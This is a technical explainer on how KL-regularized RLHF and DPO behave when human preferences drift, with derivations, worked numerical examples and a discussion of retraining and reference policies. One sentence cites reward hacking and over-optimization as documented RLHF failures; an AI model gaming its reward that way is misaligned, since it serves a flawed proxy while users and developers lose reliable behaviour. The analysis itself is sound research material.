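# What KL-regularized RLHF and DPO optimize when human preferences change

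## How preference training works and when its data are gathered

A large language model produces text by assigning probabilities to possible continuations. Developers first train it on a very large body of text, a stage called pre-training. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) points out that a pre-trained model tends to reproduce the patterns in its data, including harmful and biased ones. Afterwards, in preference training, people compare the model's answers, and the developer uses their choices to make the preferred kind of answer more probable. The two best-known methods are reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and direct preference optimization (DPO).

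Developers ask people to compare answers because nobody knows how to define a good answer with a formula, and because judging is easier than writing. For example, someone who can't write a decent poem can still pick the better of two.

### From a comparison to a reward

An annotator reads a prompt, such as a request to explain to a ten-year-old why the sky is blue, and marks which of two responses is better. Some interfaces offer finer grades, such as the eight-point scale used in Anthropic's early work on its Claude models, but Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that developers reduce such grades to a binary label before training. The label is relative, so if both responses are wrong, it records only which one the annotator considered less wrong.

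From here on, x is the prompt and y is a response. The policy, π(y|x), is the probability the model gives to response y on prompt x. The reference policy, π_ref, is the model before preference training, usually after a round of supervised fine-tuning (training on examples of good responses). The reward, r(x,y), is a number for how good response y is on prompt x.

Nobody observes the reward. The standard derivations assume that one exists behind people's choices, and they connect it to those choices through the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952:

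P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ(r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The difference inside the brackets is the margin. Suppose the first explanation of the blue sky has reward 2 and the second has reward 1. The margin is 1 and σ(1) is about 0.73, so roughly 73 of 100 annotators should choose the first explanation. Rewards of 12 and 11 would give the same 73, so we can infer only the differences between the rewards of responses to the same prompt from comparisons, not their absolute level. To fit a reward, the developer looks for the rewards that make the recorded choices most probable.

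The Bradley-Terry model treats the other 27 annotators' choices as chance variation around one fixed margin. It has no term for a group with different tastes, or for people who would have answered differently a year earlier.

### The penalty, and two routes to a trained policy

A reward fitted to a limited set of comparisons will be wrong in places, and a policy that chases it without restraint will end up in those places. *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026), a review of the field, lists reward hacking and over-optimization among the documented failures of RLHF. Developers therefore charge the policy for departing from the reference policy. The measure of departure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which for a single prompt is

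KL(π‖π_ref) = Σ_y π(y|x) · log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)).

The KL divergence between the trained policy and the reference policy is zero when the two agree and grows as they differ more. The objective is the expected reward minus β times this divergence, averaged over prompts, where the coefficient β sets the penalty per unit of divergence.

The two blue-sky explanations show what β does. Suppose they are the only possible responses, and the reference policy gives each a probability of 0.5. A new policy that gives the better one a probability of 0.9 raises the expected reward from 1.5 to 1.9, a gain of 0.4. Its KL divergence from the reference policy is about 0.37, and the penalty is β times that. With β = 0.1, the penalty is about 0.04, much smaller than the gain. With β = 1, it cancels nearly the whole gain. With β = 2, it is about 0.74, which exceeds the gain, so the reference policy scores higher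 than the new one.

RLHF has two steps, and the review mentioned above calls the procedure "fiddly". The developer first fits a reward model, typically a copy of the language model with a new final layer that outputs a score. Then the policy generates responses to a set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm (often proximal policy optimization, PPO) shifts probability towards responses that score highly after subtracting the KL penalty.

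DPO does not use a separate reward model. The best policy under the KL-penalized objective has a known formula, and DPO inverts it so that the developer can train the policy directly on the comparisons. According to *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, DPO generates no new answers during training but still needs a preferred and a rejected answer for every training prompt.

In RLHF, the policy writes new responses during training. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe, favors reinforcement learning over DPO because the reward then acts on the policy's own outputs rather than on a fixed dataset. But a reward model scores those outputs, and all its information about human preferences dates from when it was fitted. In the standard form of either method, no person gives new judgments during policy optimization.

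### Four moments, one reward function

The process has at least four steps: people label the comparisons, the developer fits a reward to the labels, the developer trains the policy, and users use the policy. DPO combines the second and third steps. Weeks or years can separate the steps, but r has no time index in the formulas above. The same function produces the labels, is the target of the fit, and appears in the objective. For the result to be meaningful to users, r must also describe what they want when they type a prompt.

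The time between labelling and training depends on the developer. Lambert describes a typical contract in which a data vendor delivers a new batch every week for six weeks. The first batches are used largely for calibration, and the developer hopes to see the data improve the model by week four or five. Meta collected data for Llama 2 in 14 such stages. With this kind of schedule, labelling and training overlap, and the newest labels may be only days old when the developer uses them.

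Developers of open models often rely on preference judgments that others gathered earlier. The *Rufus-Air* recipe uses no new human labels. Its training uses prompts from HH-RLHF, a dataset that Anthropic released in 2022, but not the annotators' choices, and its rewards come from an open reward model that another group had already fitted. *AMALIA Technical Report* (2026), on a language model for European Portuguese, describes a mixture of 478,000 preference pairs for DPO. For some of these pairs, the developers drew 32 candidate responses per prompt from their own model, scored them with a reward model published in 2024, and kept the highest- and lowest-scoring responses. They took other pairs from existing collections, two of which date from 2023. AMALIA's answers are therefore shaped by judgments of several different ages, which the DPO loss does not distinguish.

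Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025) point out in *Right Now, Wrong Then* that DPO and related methods assume the reward, explicit or implicit, is constant over time. When the reward changes, they write, the change appears in the data as label noise. In *Lecture 8* of his course on the subject, Lambert says that preferences "drift during and after labeling" and calls this a problem for the practice of collecting a label and then training on it repeatedly. The lecture gives no estimate of how large the drift is, and the size matters a good deal, because a drift that reversed one comparison in a thousand would have little practical importance.

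### Four kinds of change

"Preferences change" can mean several things, and the mathematics treats them differently.

The same people may change their minds. In March, an annotator may prefer an answer that recommends a certain painkiller, then reject it in June after a safety warning. Son and colleagues mention new information, social influence and cultural trends as causes. This is preference drift in the strict sense, because the reward people hold at time t, written r_t, has changed. A tired annotator's misclick is not drift, because it leaves r_t unchanged.

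The choices in a preference dataset can shift because different people do the labelling, even if no individual changes their mind. Son and colleagues count a change in labeller demographics among the causes of drift, and its effect on a fitted reward can look identical to that of individuals changing their minds. The two are still worth distinguishing, because a change of labellers raises the question of whose view should count. Lambert notes that professional workforces produce the datasets for the most popular models. He leaves open whether judgments made in that workplace carry over to end users, and whether annotators apply their own values or the instructions they are given. Those instructions can also change. If buyer and vendor sharpen the goals during the first weeks of a contract, labels from week one and week five may differ for that reason alone. A date on each label would reveal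 that something had shifted, but to identify the cause a developer would also need to know who gave the label and under which instructions.

Prompt shift occurs when the mix of prompts changes but people's judgments of the responses do not. Suppose programming questions make up a tenth of the labelled prompts but, a year later, four tenths of what users ask. The reward for each response to a given prompt is the same, and only the frequencies of the prompts have changed. In the usual formulation, as in *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026), the objective averages over the prompts in the training dataset, so it does not reflect later changes in what users ask. Son and colleagues let the reward vary with time but hold the prompt distribution and the reference policy fixed, so their analysis covers only drift.

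Finally, the model itself may change what people want, whereas a safety warning or a new vendor would have come along whatever policy the developer had trained. Users who spend months with an assistant get used to the typical tone and length of its answers, and may come to judge other answers by that standard. Lambert has observed, but not measured, that since the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, a user can think a model is less intelligent because it replies too fast. If the effect is real, it creates a difficulty that the other changes do not, because the reward then depends on the policy. A developer who picks a policy would also be picking, in part, the preferences by which people will later judge it.

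Given the four moments and four kinds of change, saying that preference training fits a model to "human preferences" is not specific enough. We also need to specify whose preferences the trained policy serves, and at what time.

### What developers report in 2026

Leading companies still use preference training, now alongside other methods. In *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026) name RLHF and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards as particularly effective post-training techniques. The latter replaces human judgment with an automatic check, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct. DPO is most established among open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. It has become a standard alternative to RLHF for these models, according to *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals*.

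Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, a disclosure for the European market, lists "prompts and preference data used during reinforcement learning" as part of the training corpus. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, a smaller model, reports that crowd workers help improve the company's models through "preference selection", among other tasks. The card also says that post-training aims for behaviour in line with Claude's constitution, which sets out the values Anthropic wants the model to have. The annotators' taste is therefore not the only target, and the constitution's text stays the same between revisions, although people's interpretation of it might change.

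OpenAI discloses less on this point. *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch page for OpenAI's flagship model, credits advances in pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment but does not describe the training signal. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) covers user interactions with ChatGPT and the coding product Codex, and data that OpenAI and its vendors create, but does not mention preference labels. Lambert writes that the balance between human and AI-generated preference data in the latest models is unknown. Another chapter of *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports that synthetic preference data perform comparably in academic work, but that the leading laboratories guard their human data as a competitive advantage, which is indirect evidence that human data still matter.

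Both European summaries give a latest date of data collection, July 2026 for Claude Opus 5 and 6 August 2026 for GPT-6 Astra. These dates cover the entire corpus, including web pages, so they don't show how old the newest or oldest preference labels are, or whether developers refresh them. Anthropic also says it may train on chats that users have sent feedback about, for instance with the thumbs buttons, which would be one way for recent opinions to enter the training data.

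The better evidence that developers refresh their preference data is Lambert's account of how they collect it. Developers keep buying new labels because they want comparisons between responses from the current family of models. Each model writes in its own way, so labels on an older model's responses are less useful for training the new one. Although developers don't buy the new labels to track changes in people's preferences, the labels still record current opinions. The old labels may stay in the training mixture, however. Neither summary reports how old the preference data are, whether the company discards them after a certain time, or whether it ever has annotators label an old pair of responses again.

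## The best policy under a KL penalty, and the cost of a changed reward

For any reward function, we can write an exact formula for the policy that maximizes the KL-penalized objective, without training a model. The same algebra gives every other policy's score on that objective, so if people's preferences change after training, we can calculate how far the old policy scores below the best one for the new reward.

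### Deriving the RLHF optimum

Take a single prompt and leave x out of the notation. The KL-penalized objective then gives a policy π the score

J(π) = Σ_y π(y) r(y) − β Σ_y π(y) log(π(y)/π_ref(y)).

Since r(y) equals β log exp(r(y)/β), we can move the reward inside the logarithm:

J(π) = −β Σ_y π(y) log[ π(y) / (π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β)) ].

The denominator is now a weight for each response, namely its probability under the reference policy multiplied by exp(r(y)/β). The weights do not usually add up to one. Their sum is the normalizing constant, Z = Σ_y π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β), and dividing by it turns them into probabilities:

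π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

The denominator in J is therefore Z times π*(y). The logarithm splits into two parts, and because the probabilities π(y) add up to one, log Z comes out of the sum:

J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π‖π*).

Z depends on the reference policy, the reward and β, but not on π, so the only way to raise the score is to reduce the divergence from π*. By Gibbs' inequality, this divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when π and π* are identical. So π* is the unique maximizer, and its score is β log Z. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), which introduced DPO, gives this argument in an appendix. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) gives the identity in the form above, with the condition that Z is finite.

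We can check it on the two explanations of the blue sky, which have rewards 2 and 1 and a reference probability of 0.5 each. With β = 1, π* gives the better explanation a probability of σ(1), about 0.73, and scores 1.62. The policy that gave it 0.9 has a divergence of about 0.09 from π*, so it should score 1.62 − 0.09 = 1.53. Calculating the score directly, as its expected reward of 1.9 minus its penalty of 0.37, also gives 1.53.

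In this example, with β = 1, the best policy gives the better explanation exactly as often as annotators choose it, 73 times in 100. With β = 0.1, the probability that it gives the better explanation rises to 0.99995. A small β turns a moderate majority among annotators into near certainty in the model, which will matter when most annotators come to prefer the other explanation.

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a second proof, using calculus. It adds a Lagrange multiplier λ to make the probabilities sum to one, then sets the derivative of the objective with respect to each π(y) to zero, which gives r(y) − β(log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + 1) + λ = 0. Solving for π(y) gives the same formula, which the paper describes as the base policy "exponentially tilted" by the reward.

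In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) interpret the formula as a Bayesian update in which the reference policy is the prior, exp(r/β) is the evidence, and π* is the posterior. On this view, the penalty defines a target distribution that keeps much of the variety in the original model. They point out that without the penalty, the best policy would put all its probability on the highest-reward response, even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly.

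The proof assumes an unrestricted policy class, but a neural network may not be able to represent π* exactly, and training may not reach it. Rafailov and colleagues compared DPO with PPO on a task where the true reward was available, writing film reviews with positive sentiment. The two methods optimize the same objective, but DPO reached higher reward at every level of KL divergence, even when PPO had access to the true reward, so PPO's policies can't have been optimal. Korbak and colleagues distinguish choosing a target from training a policy to reach it. Better optimization can't correct a target that is wrong because preferences have changed.

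### Origins in robot control

The exponential formula is older than RLHF. In *Reinforcement Learning by Reward-weighted Regression for Operational Space Control*, Peters and Schaal (2007) wanted a robot arm to learn motor commands without a model of its own mechanics. Their algorithm tries out actions, weights each one by an exponential transformation of its reward, and fits a new policy to the weighted actions. They derived it without a KL penalty, using expectation-maximization, a statistical method that alternates between weighting the data and fitting the model. A parameter in their exponential plays a role similar to 1/β. They adjusted this parameter during learning, which made learning four times faster in a simple one-dimensional example.

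Peters, Mülling and Altün (2010) introduced the KL divergence into the derivation in *Relative Entropy Policy Search*. They maximized expected reward under a fixed upper bound on the divergence between the new behaviour and the observed data. Their solution multiplies the observed distribution by the exponential of the Bellman error divided by a number η. The Bellman error is the immediate reward plus the expected change in the value of the robot's situation. η takes the place of β, but the algorithm computes it from the bound and the data.

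Peng, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Advantage-Weighted Regression*, also began with a bound and obtained a policy of the form μ(a|s) exp(A/β)/Z(s). Here μ is the policy that generated the data, s is the state, a is the action, and A is the advantage, which is how much better the action turned out than μ does on average in that state. Peng and colleagues found that they could hold β constant, as developers commonly do in RLHF, instead of recomputing it. They also had to cap the exponential weights, which occasionally became large enough to disrupt training.

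Rafailov and colleagues credit the formula to earlier work, including the 2007 and 2019 papers. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) proves the same result for an agent's entire trajectory rather than a single answer, with the reward attached to the sequence of states.

The robotics papers also held parts of the problem fixed. Peters and Schaal treated the distribution of states as fixed, and Peters and colleagues assumed a stationary decision process, in which the same action in the same state always has the same expected consequences. This was reasonable for their robots. In the 2010 table-tennis experiment, the reward was 1 for a successful hit and 0 for a miss, and what counts as a hit doesn't change over time. In RLHF the reward represents people's opinions, which can change, so the assumption is much less safe.

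### Where the proof relies on a fixed reward

The proof treats β log Z as a constant, which is valid only if the reward does not depend on π. If changing the policy also changed the reward, every candidate policy would have its own Z and π*. A policy could then match its own π* and still score worse than another because its Z was lower. The calculus version of the proof would also fail, because the derivative would contain extra terms for the effect of π(y) on the reward. A later section covers rewards that depend on the policy.

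When the reward changes over time, the algebra still holds at each moment, so each reward r_t has its own constant Z_t and its own optimal policy. But the proof shows only that a policy is best for the reward in the formula, so today's optimal policy is best for next year's users only if their reward is the same.

The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) explicitly states part of this assumption, that the reward model and the reference model are fixed for a given prompt and response. A stored reward model stays fixed, but the preferences of the people who supplied its labels may change.

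### The cost of keeping the old policy

Suppose people hold the reward r_0 when the developer trains the model and finds the optimal policy for that reward, π_0. The reward then changes to r_1 = r_0 + Δ, where Δ(y) is the change for response y. The reference policy and β stay the same. We derive the results below from the identity above; they are not quoted from these papers.

The new optimum, π_1, is proportional to π_ref exp((r_0 + Δ)/β). The factor π_ref exp(r_0/β) is proportional to π_0, so

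π_1(y) ∝ π_0(y) exp(Δ(y)/β).

We can compute the new optimal policy from the old one using only the change in reward. Responses that people like more than before gain probability relative to those they like less than before, by a factor that grows exponentially with the difference between their changes in reward.

The identity for r_1 gives the score of the old policy as β log Z_1 − β KL(π_0‖π_1). The best possible score is β log Z_1. The cost of keeping the old policy is the gap between them:

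cost = β KL(π_0‖π_1).

Substituting the formula for π_1 turns this into

cost = β log E[exp(Δ/β)] − E[Δ],

where E is the average over responses drawn from π_0. The first term has the form that control theorists call an entropic risk measure. *Unifying Entropy Regularization in Optimal Control* (2025) relies on a dual representation of this measure in which exponential tilting again gives the optimum.

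Both forms of the cost are exact, however large the change in reward. The first applies more widely, because β KL(π‖π_1) is the shortfall of any policy π, including one that training did not fully optimize. The second requires the old policy to be exactly optimal for r_0. The cost is the loss in penalized score, so it is in units of reward and includes any difference in the KL penalty. Users see only the answers, so their own loss can be larger or smaller.

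If Δ is small relative to β, the logarithm expands into a simpler expression:

cost ≈ Var(Δ)/(2β),

with the variance again taken over responses from the old policy. The average change drops out, and only the differences between responses remain. Doubling a small change roughly quadruples its cost, so slight drift may be nearly harmless while drift a few times larger is expensive.

If the reward changes by the same amount for every response to a prompt, the old policy remains optimal, however large the change. For example, if people become harder to please and every answer loses three points, the factor exp(−3/β) cancels in the normalization and π_1 equals π_0. Rafailov and colleagues prove this for any two reward functions that differ only by an amount that depends on the prompt. Users may be less satisfied than before, but retraining under the same objective would not help them.

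The variance formula can be inaccurate for large changes in reward, because the exact cost also depends on whether the reward falls for a likely answer or an unlikely one. In the painkiller example, suppose there are two possible answers, β is 0.1, and the safety warning lowers the reward of the answer recommending the painkiller by 1. The cost is 0.53 if the old policy gave this answer with probability 0.99, and 0.009 if it gave it with probability 0.01. The approximation gives about 0.05 in both cases, because the variance is the same.

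This asymmetry can make the cost hard to estimate. A developer could draw responses from the old policy and ask people how much their opinion of each had changed, but the average of exp(Δ/β) may depend mostly on responses that the old policy almost never gives. In the first painkiller case, about 60 percent of 50-answer samples would not include the safe alternative. In those samples, every answer would have lost the same amount of reward, so the estimated cost would be zero.

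### A reversed preference

The harm from a changed reward is easiest to see when people's preferences reverse. Suppose a prompt has two possible responses, and the reference policy gives them equal probability. Their rewards are 1 and 0 during training, but 0 and 1 by the time users see the model. So 73 of 100 people prefer the first response before the change, and 27 prefer it afterwards. We calculated the numbers below for this invented case, and they are not measurements on a language model.

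With β = 0.5, the old policy gives the first response with probability σ(2), or 0.881. Under the new reward, its expected reward is 0.119 and its KL penalty is 0.164, so it scores −0.045. The new optimum gives the second response with probability 0.881 and scores 0.717. Keeping the old policy therefore lowers the score by 0.76 compared with the new optimum.

The untrained reference policy would score 0.5, since it picks the better response half the time and incurs no KL penalty. After the reversal, the model therefore scores lower than it would have without preference training. A developer who still evaluates the model with the old reward would not notice, because under r_0 the old policy still scores 0.717, the highest score possible.

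The same calculation for other values of β gives:

| β | Old policy's probability of the first response | Old policy's score under the new reward | Best possible score | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | above 0.999 | −0.069 | 0.931 | 1.000 |
| 0.5 | 0.881 | −0.045 | 0.717 | 0.762 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.158 | 0.620 | 0.462 |
| 2 | 0.622 | 0.317 | 0.562 | 0.245 |
| 5 | 0.550 | 0.425 | 0.525 | 0.100 |

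In every row, the old policy scores below the reference policy's 0.5. Because the example is symmetrical, the old and new optima have the same KL penalty, so the old policy falls short of the new optimum only in expected reward. This shortfall can't exceed 1, the difference between the two rewards.

At β = 2 in the table, the variance approximation gives 0.235, close to the exact cost of 0.245. At β = 0.5 it gives 0.42, little more than half the exact cost, because changes of ±1 are no longer small relative to β.

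The range of β is realistic in that Rafailov and colleagues tried values from 0.05 to 5 in their sentiment experiment. But β means little without the scale of the rewards, because doubling every reward has the same effect on the optimal policy as halving β. Korbak and colleagues note that β can be absorbed into the reward. In this example, the Bradley-Terry model sets the scale of the rewards.

### What a larger β protects against

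In the table, a larger β is safer in absolute terms if preferences completely reverse, because the old policy has moved less far in the wrong direction. But a larger β also means a smaller gain if preferences stay the same. As long as the original reward holds, training improves on the reference policy by 0.217 at β = 0.5, but by only 0.062 at β = 2.

At β = 0.5, the expected gain from training on the old reward exceeds the expected loss, as measured by the objective, if the probability of a reversal is below about 28 percent. The threshold is about 25 percent at β = 2 and about 43 percent at β = 0.1. Since β doesn't affect how likely people are to change their minds, a larger β makes both the gain and the loss smaller in this example without making training more likely to be worthwhile.

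The cost of drift can also be small when β is small. Suppose the original rewards are again 1 and 0, but people come to like the first response even more, and the rewards become 2 and 0. With β = 0.1, the cost is about 0.00004, because the old policy already gives the first response almost every time. With β = 1, the cost is 0.083, because the new optimum would give the first response with probability 0.88 instead of 0.73. With β = 10, the cost falls to 0.012, because neither policy moves far from the reference.

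When β is very small, how much the old policy loses depends mainly on whether the best response has changed. The old policy almost always gives the response that was best under r_0, so its loss approaches the difference in r_1 between the new best response and the old one. If the best response is still the same, the loss approaches zero, even if all the other responses have changed places. With a moderate β, changes further down the ranking matter too, because the policy still gives those responses some of the time.

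The cost for a set of prompts is the average of the costs per prompt, so it depends on which prompts users send. With the rewards in the table, a reversal on one prompt in a thousand adds at most 0.001 to the average.

### Retraining from the old model

When a developer learns that preferences have changed, the obvious response is to collect new labels, fit r_1 and train again. The result depends on which model serves as the reference policy in the second round. If it is the original π_ref, the new optimum is π_1, as it should be. If the developer instead uses the current model, π_0, as the new reference, the best policy is proportional to

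π_0 exp(r_1/β) ∝ π_ref exp((r_0 + r_1)/β).

The old reward still counts in full, alongside the new one. In the reversed-preference example, the two rewards add up to 1 for each response, so the second round of training returns the model to its original probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5, even though the labels were accurate in both rounds. At β = 0.5, this policy scores 0.5, while the best possible score is 0.717.

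In Bayesian terms, the second round adds the new preferences to the old ones as if both were valid evidence, although people have withdrawn the old ones. Peters and colleagues' algorithm has the same structure when it runs repeatedly, since each update multiplies the previous policy by a new exponential factor. This is how the robot keeps improving while the reward stays the same, but if the reward changes, the earlier factors still favor the old behavior until later ones outweigh them.

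A developer can avoid the double counting in two ways. The first is to measure the KL penalty from the original reference policy, even if training starts from the current model's parameters. The starting point may affect how quickly training converges, but it does not appear in the formula for the optimum. The second is to keep π_0 as the reference and train on the change in reward, Δ, instead of on r_1. Both lead to π_1 in theory, but the second works only if the developer has kept the old reward model, and errors in either reward model affect Δ.

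## Where the DPO derivation uses a single reward

The formula for the RLHF optimum gives the one best policy for each reward. DPO inverts this formula to find the reward for which a given policy is best. Rafailov and colleagues turn this into a training loss in a few lines of algebra, one of which requires the reward behind the labels to be the same as the reward the policy maximizes.

### The derivation, line by line

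The derivation starts with the labels. Rafailov and colleagues write r* for the reward behind people's choices and assume that a "static dataset" records those choices according to the Bradley-Terry model. They then take the RLHF optimum for a reward r:

π_r(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x).

At this point r can be any reward function and has no connection to the labels. Alami, Abubaker and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Regularization of Self-Play Language Models*, describe the formula as an explicit mapping between a reward and its optimal policy. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the mapping in the other direction:

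r(x,y) = β log(π_r(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x).

The first term on the right is the implicit reward, which we can compute from the probabilities two models give to a response. The second term is impractical to compute because Z(x) sums over every possible response, but it is the same for all responses to a prompt.

In the blue-sky example with β = 1, the optimal policy gives the two explanations probabilities of 0.731 and 0.269, and the reference policy gives each 0.5. The implicit rewards are therefore 0.38 and −0.62. Adding log Z (1.62) to each recovers the original rewards of 2 and 1.

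Rafailov and colleagues next apply the inverted formula to r*, the reward behind the labels, and write π* for its optimal policy. The Bradley-Terry model needs only the margin between two responses, so β log Z(x) appears twice with opposite signs and cancels:

r*(x,y₁) − r*(x,y₂) = β log(π*(y₁|x)/π_ref(y₁|x)) − β log(π*(y₂|x)/π_ref(y₂|x)).

In the example, 0.38 − (−0.62) = 1, which is the correct margin. The probability of each label now depends only on π* and π_ref. The last step replaces the unknown π* with a trainable policy π_θ and looks for the parameters that make the recorded choices most probable. With y_w for the chosen response and y_l for the rejected one, the loss is

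L(π_θ) = −E[log σ(β log(π_θ(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − β log(π_θ(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)))].

This is the usual loss for fitting a reward model, with the implicit reward in place of the reward model's score. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, every reward function equals the implicit reward of some policy, up to a term that depends only on the prompt. DPO can therefore represent any pattern of preferences that a Bradley-Terry reward model can.

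### Three rewards under one symbol

We can distinguish three rewards. The label reward is the one people held when they compared the responses. The target reward is the one for which the trained policy is optimal. The user reward is the one held by the people who later read the model's answers.

The derivation equates the label reward and the target reward when it applies the inverted formula to r*. The formula for the optimum would also hold for another reward, but the labels would then carry no information about the policy. The user reward does not appear in the derivation, so the algebra does not relate it to the other two.

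In one of Rafailov and colleagues' experiments, all three coincide by design. In the film-review task, the same sentiment classifier produced the labels and scored the trained policies. The task is a good test of how well DPO optimizes, but it can't show what happens when users and annotators disagree.

The summarization task is closer to ordinary use. The labels came from annotators on an earlier project, while OpenAI's GPT-4 and a group of human volunteers judged the results. When GPT-4 only had to choose the better summary, DPO's summaries beat PPO's in 47 percent of comparisons. DPO's win rate was 54 percent when GPT-4 also had to consider conciseness, and 58 percent when the volunteers judged. Rafailov and colleagues had noticed that GPT-4 tended to choose longer and more repetitive summaries than people did. The differences in win rate come from the judges and questions, not drift,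 but they show that the choice of user reward can decide which of two methods appears better.

### The derivation with dated rewards

Now suppose that the reward depends on the date t. People choose according to r_t, whose optimal policy is π_t and whose normalizing constant is Z_t(x). Inverting the formula gives

r_t(x,y) = β log(π_t(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z_t(x).

If an annotator compares two responses at date t, both rewards contain the same β log Z_t(x), which cancels as before:

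P_t(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ(β log(π_t(y₁|x)/π_ref(y₁|x)) − β log(π_t(y₂|x)/π_ref(y₂|x))).

The β log Z term therefore cancels at every date, but only because the annotator judges both responses at the same time. Suppose a developer instead builds a pair from one rating made in March and another made in June, and every answer's reward has fallen by three points in between. Then β log Z has also fallen by three and no longer cancels, so the answer rated in June would look three points worse than it should.

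The loss in the last line of the derivation uses the same π_θ for every label, but a label from date t provides information about π_t. One policy can equal π_t at all dates only if the rewards at different dates differ by an amount that depends on the prompt alone. After any other change, π_t differs between dates, but DPO still fits a single policy. In the reversed-preference example with β = 0.5, π_t gives the first response probability 0.881 before the change and 0.119 afterwards. A later section works out how the policy that DPO reaches depends on the mixture of label dates.

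A developer could restore the single reward by including the date in the prompt. Since the prompt x would then include the date t, one function r(x,y) could describe all the rewards, and one policy could give different answers for different dates. But users write their prompts after the last label is collected, so the policy would have to extrapolate to dates without labels.

r_t can change even when people's tastes don't. Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, writes DPO's coefficient as the strength of the KL penalty divided by the annotators' noise level. The standard derivation sets that noise level to one. Suppose annotators keep the same tastes but become twice as consistent, perhaps because the instructions improve. The margin rises from 1 to 2, and the share who choose the better blue-sky explanation rises from 73 to 88 percent. With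 β = 1, the optimal policy's log-odds of giving that explanation rather than the other also rise by 1. We can't tell from the labels alone whether people care more about the difference or are choosing more carefully.

In the gradient of the DPO loss, each comparison has a weight of σ(implicit reward of y_l − implicit reward of y_w), which is large when the policy's implicit reward ranks the pair in the opposite order from the label. This helps the policy adapt just after preferences reverse, because the new labels conflict with its ranking and so have large weights. Once the policy has adapted, any old labels still in the dataset conflict with its ranking instead, and each has a larger weight than a new label. For example, if the implicit reward is now 1 higher for the newly preferred response, a new label for that response has a weight of 0.27, while an old label for the other response has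 a weight of 0.73.

### What a developer must retrain

DPO represents the reward only as a ratio between the policy and the reference policy, so changing the reward means changing the policy. After preferences shift, the developer must collect new comparisons and train the policy on them.

In RLHF, the developer can refit the reward model and check it against held-out new labels before changing the policy. Until the policy is retrained, users still get the answers that scored well under the old reward. The developer then has to retrain the policy and, with PPO, the value function, which estimates how much reward a partly written answer will earn. *Foundations of Large Language Models* notes that the reward model is used to train both the policy and the value function.

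A refitted reward model can help users sooner if the developer generates several answers to each prompt and returns the one with the highest score. Rafailov and colleagues used this method, called best-of-N sampling, as a baseline. It performed well, but they judged it impractical even for moderate N because every query requires N answers. In their dialogue experiment, performance levelled off at about 128 answers per prompt.

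RLHF can also use information that doesn't come as comparisons. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) says the main disadvantage of DPO is that it can learn only from preference data, while other policy-gradient methods can use any reward function. After the safety warning about the painkiller, an RLHF developer could subtract a penalty from the reward of every answer that recommends the drug. A DPO developer would have to express the same rule as pairs of answers. Once those pairs exist, though, DPO needs only one round of training, so it isn't necessarily slower to update.

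The choice of reference policy matters as much for DPO as for RLHF, since with enough Bradley-Terry labels both have the same optimum. If the developer uses the old policy as the new reference, the old reward again counts in full. Alami and colleagues use a compromise in self-play fine-tuning, in which a model learns to favor human-written answers over answers from its own earlier versions. To make training more stable, they take as reference a geometric mixture of the previous policy, with exponent α, and the original model, with exponent 1 − α. Applied to a changed reward, our formula for the optimum gives

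π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) exp((α r_0(x,y) + r_1(x,y))/β),

so α is the fraction of the old reward that remains. With α = 0, only the new reward counts.

Old preferences can also enter through the original reference policy. When Rafailov and colleagues had no supervised model that matched their dataset, as in the dialogue experiment, they made one by training on the preferred responses. Suppose 73 percent of the old labels favor the first of two responses, and a reference policy trained this way gives that response a probability of 0.73. If preferences then reverse, so that 73 percent of new labels favor the second response, running DPO on those labels with the same reference policy and β = 1 gives each response a probability of 0.5. With a neutral reference policy, the second response would have had a probability of 0.73. Replacing every label in the loss therefore doesn't remove the influence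 of the old preferences if the reference policy was also trained on them.

### Does the equivalence depend on the ranking?

The comparison of the two methods so far has relied on their having the same optimum. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, a paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning, argue that this is true only under a condition. They define the log ratio of a policy as

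δ_π = log π(y_w|x) − log π(y_l|x),

which is positive when the policy gives the preferred response a higher probability. From the formula for the optimum,

δ_π* = δ_ref + (r*(x,y_w) − r*(x,y_l))/β.

If the reference policy strongly favors the rejected response, the margin may be too small to compensate, leaving δ_π* negative. Yang and colleagues claim that DPO and RLHF optimize equivalent objectives if and only if δ_π* is positive for every pair in the dataset.

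We can test this on an example where A and B are the only possible responses. Suppose the reference log ratio is −3, β is 1 and the margin is 1, so that 73.1 percent of annotators prefer A. The reference policy gives A a probability of 4.7 percent. The RLHF optimum has a log ratio of −3 + 1 = −2, which gives A a probability of 11.9 percent. RLHF more than doubles the probability of A but leaves B much more likely, so the pair violates the condition.

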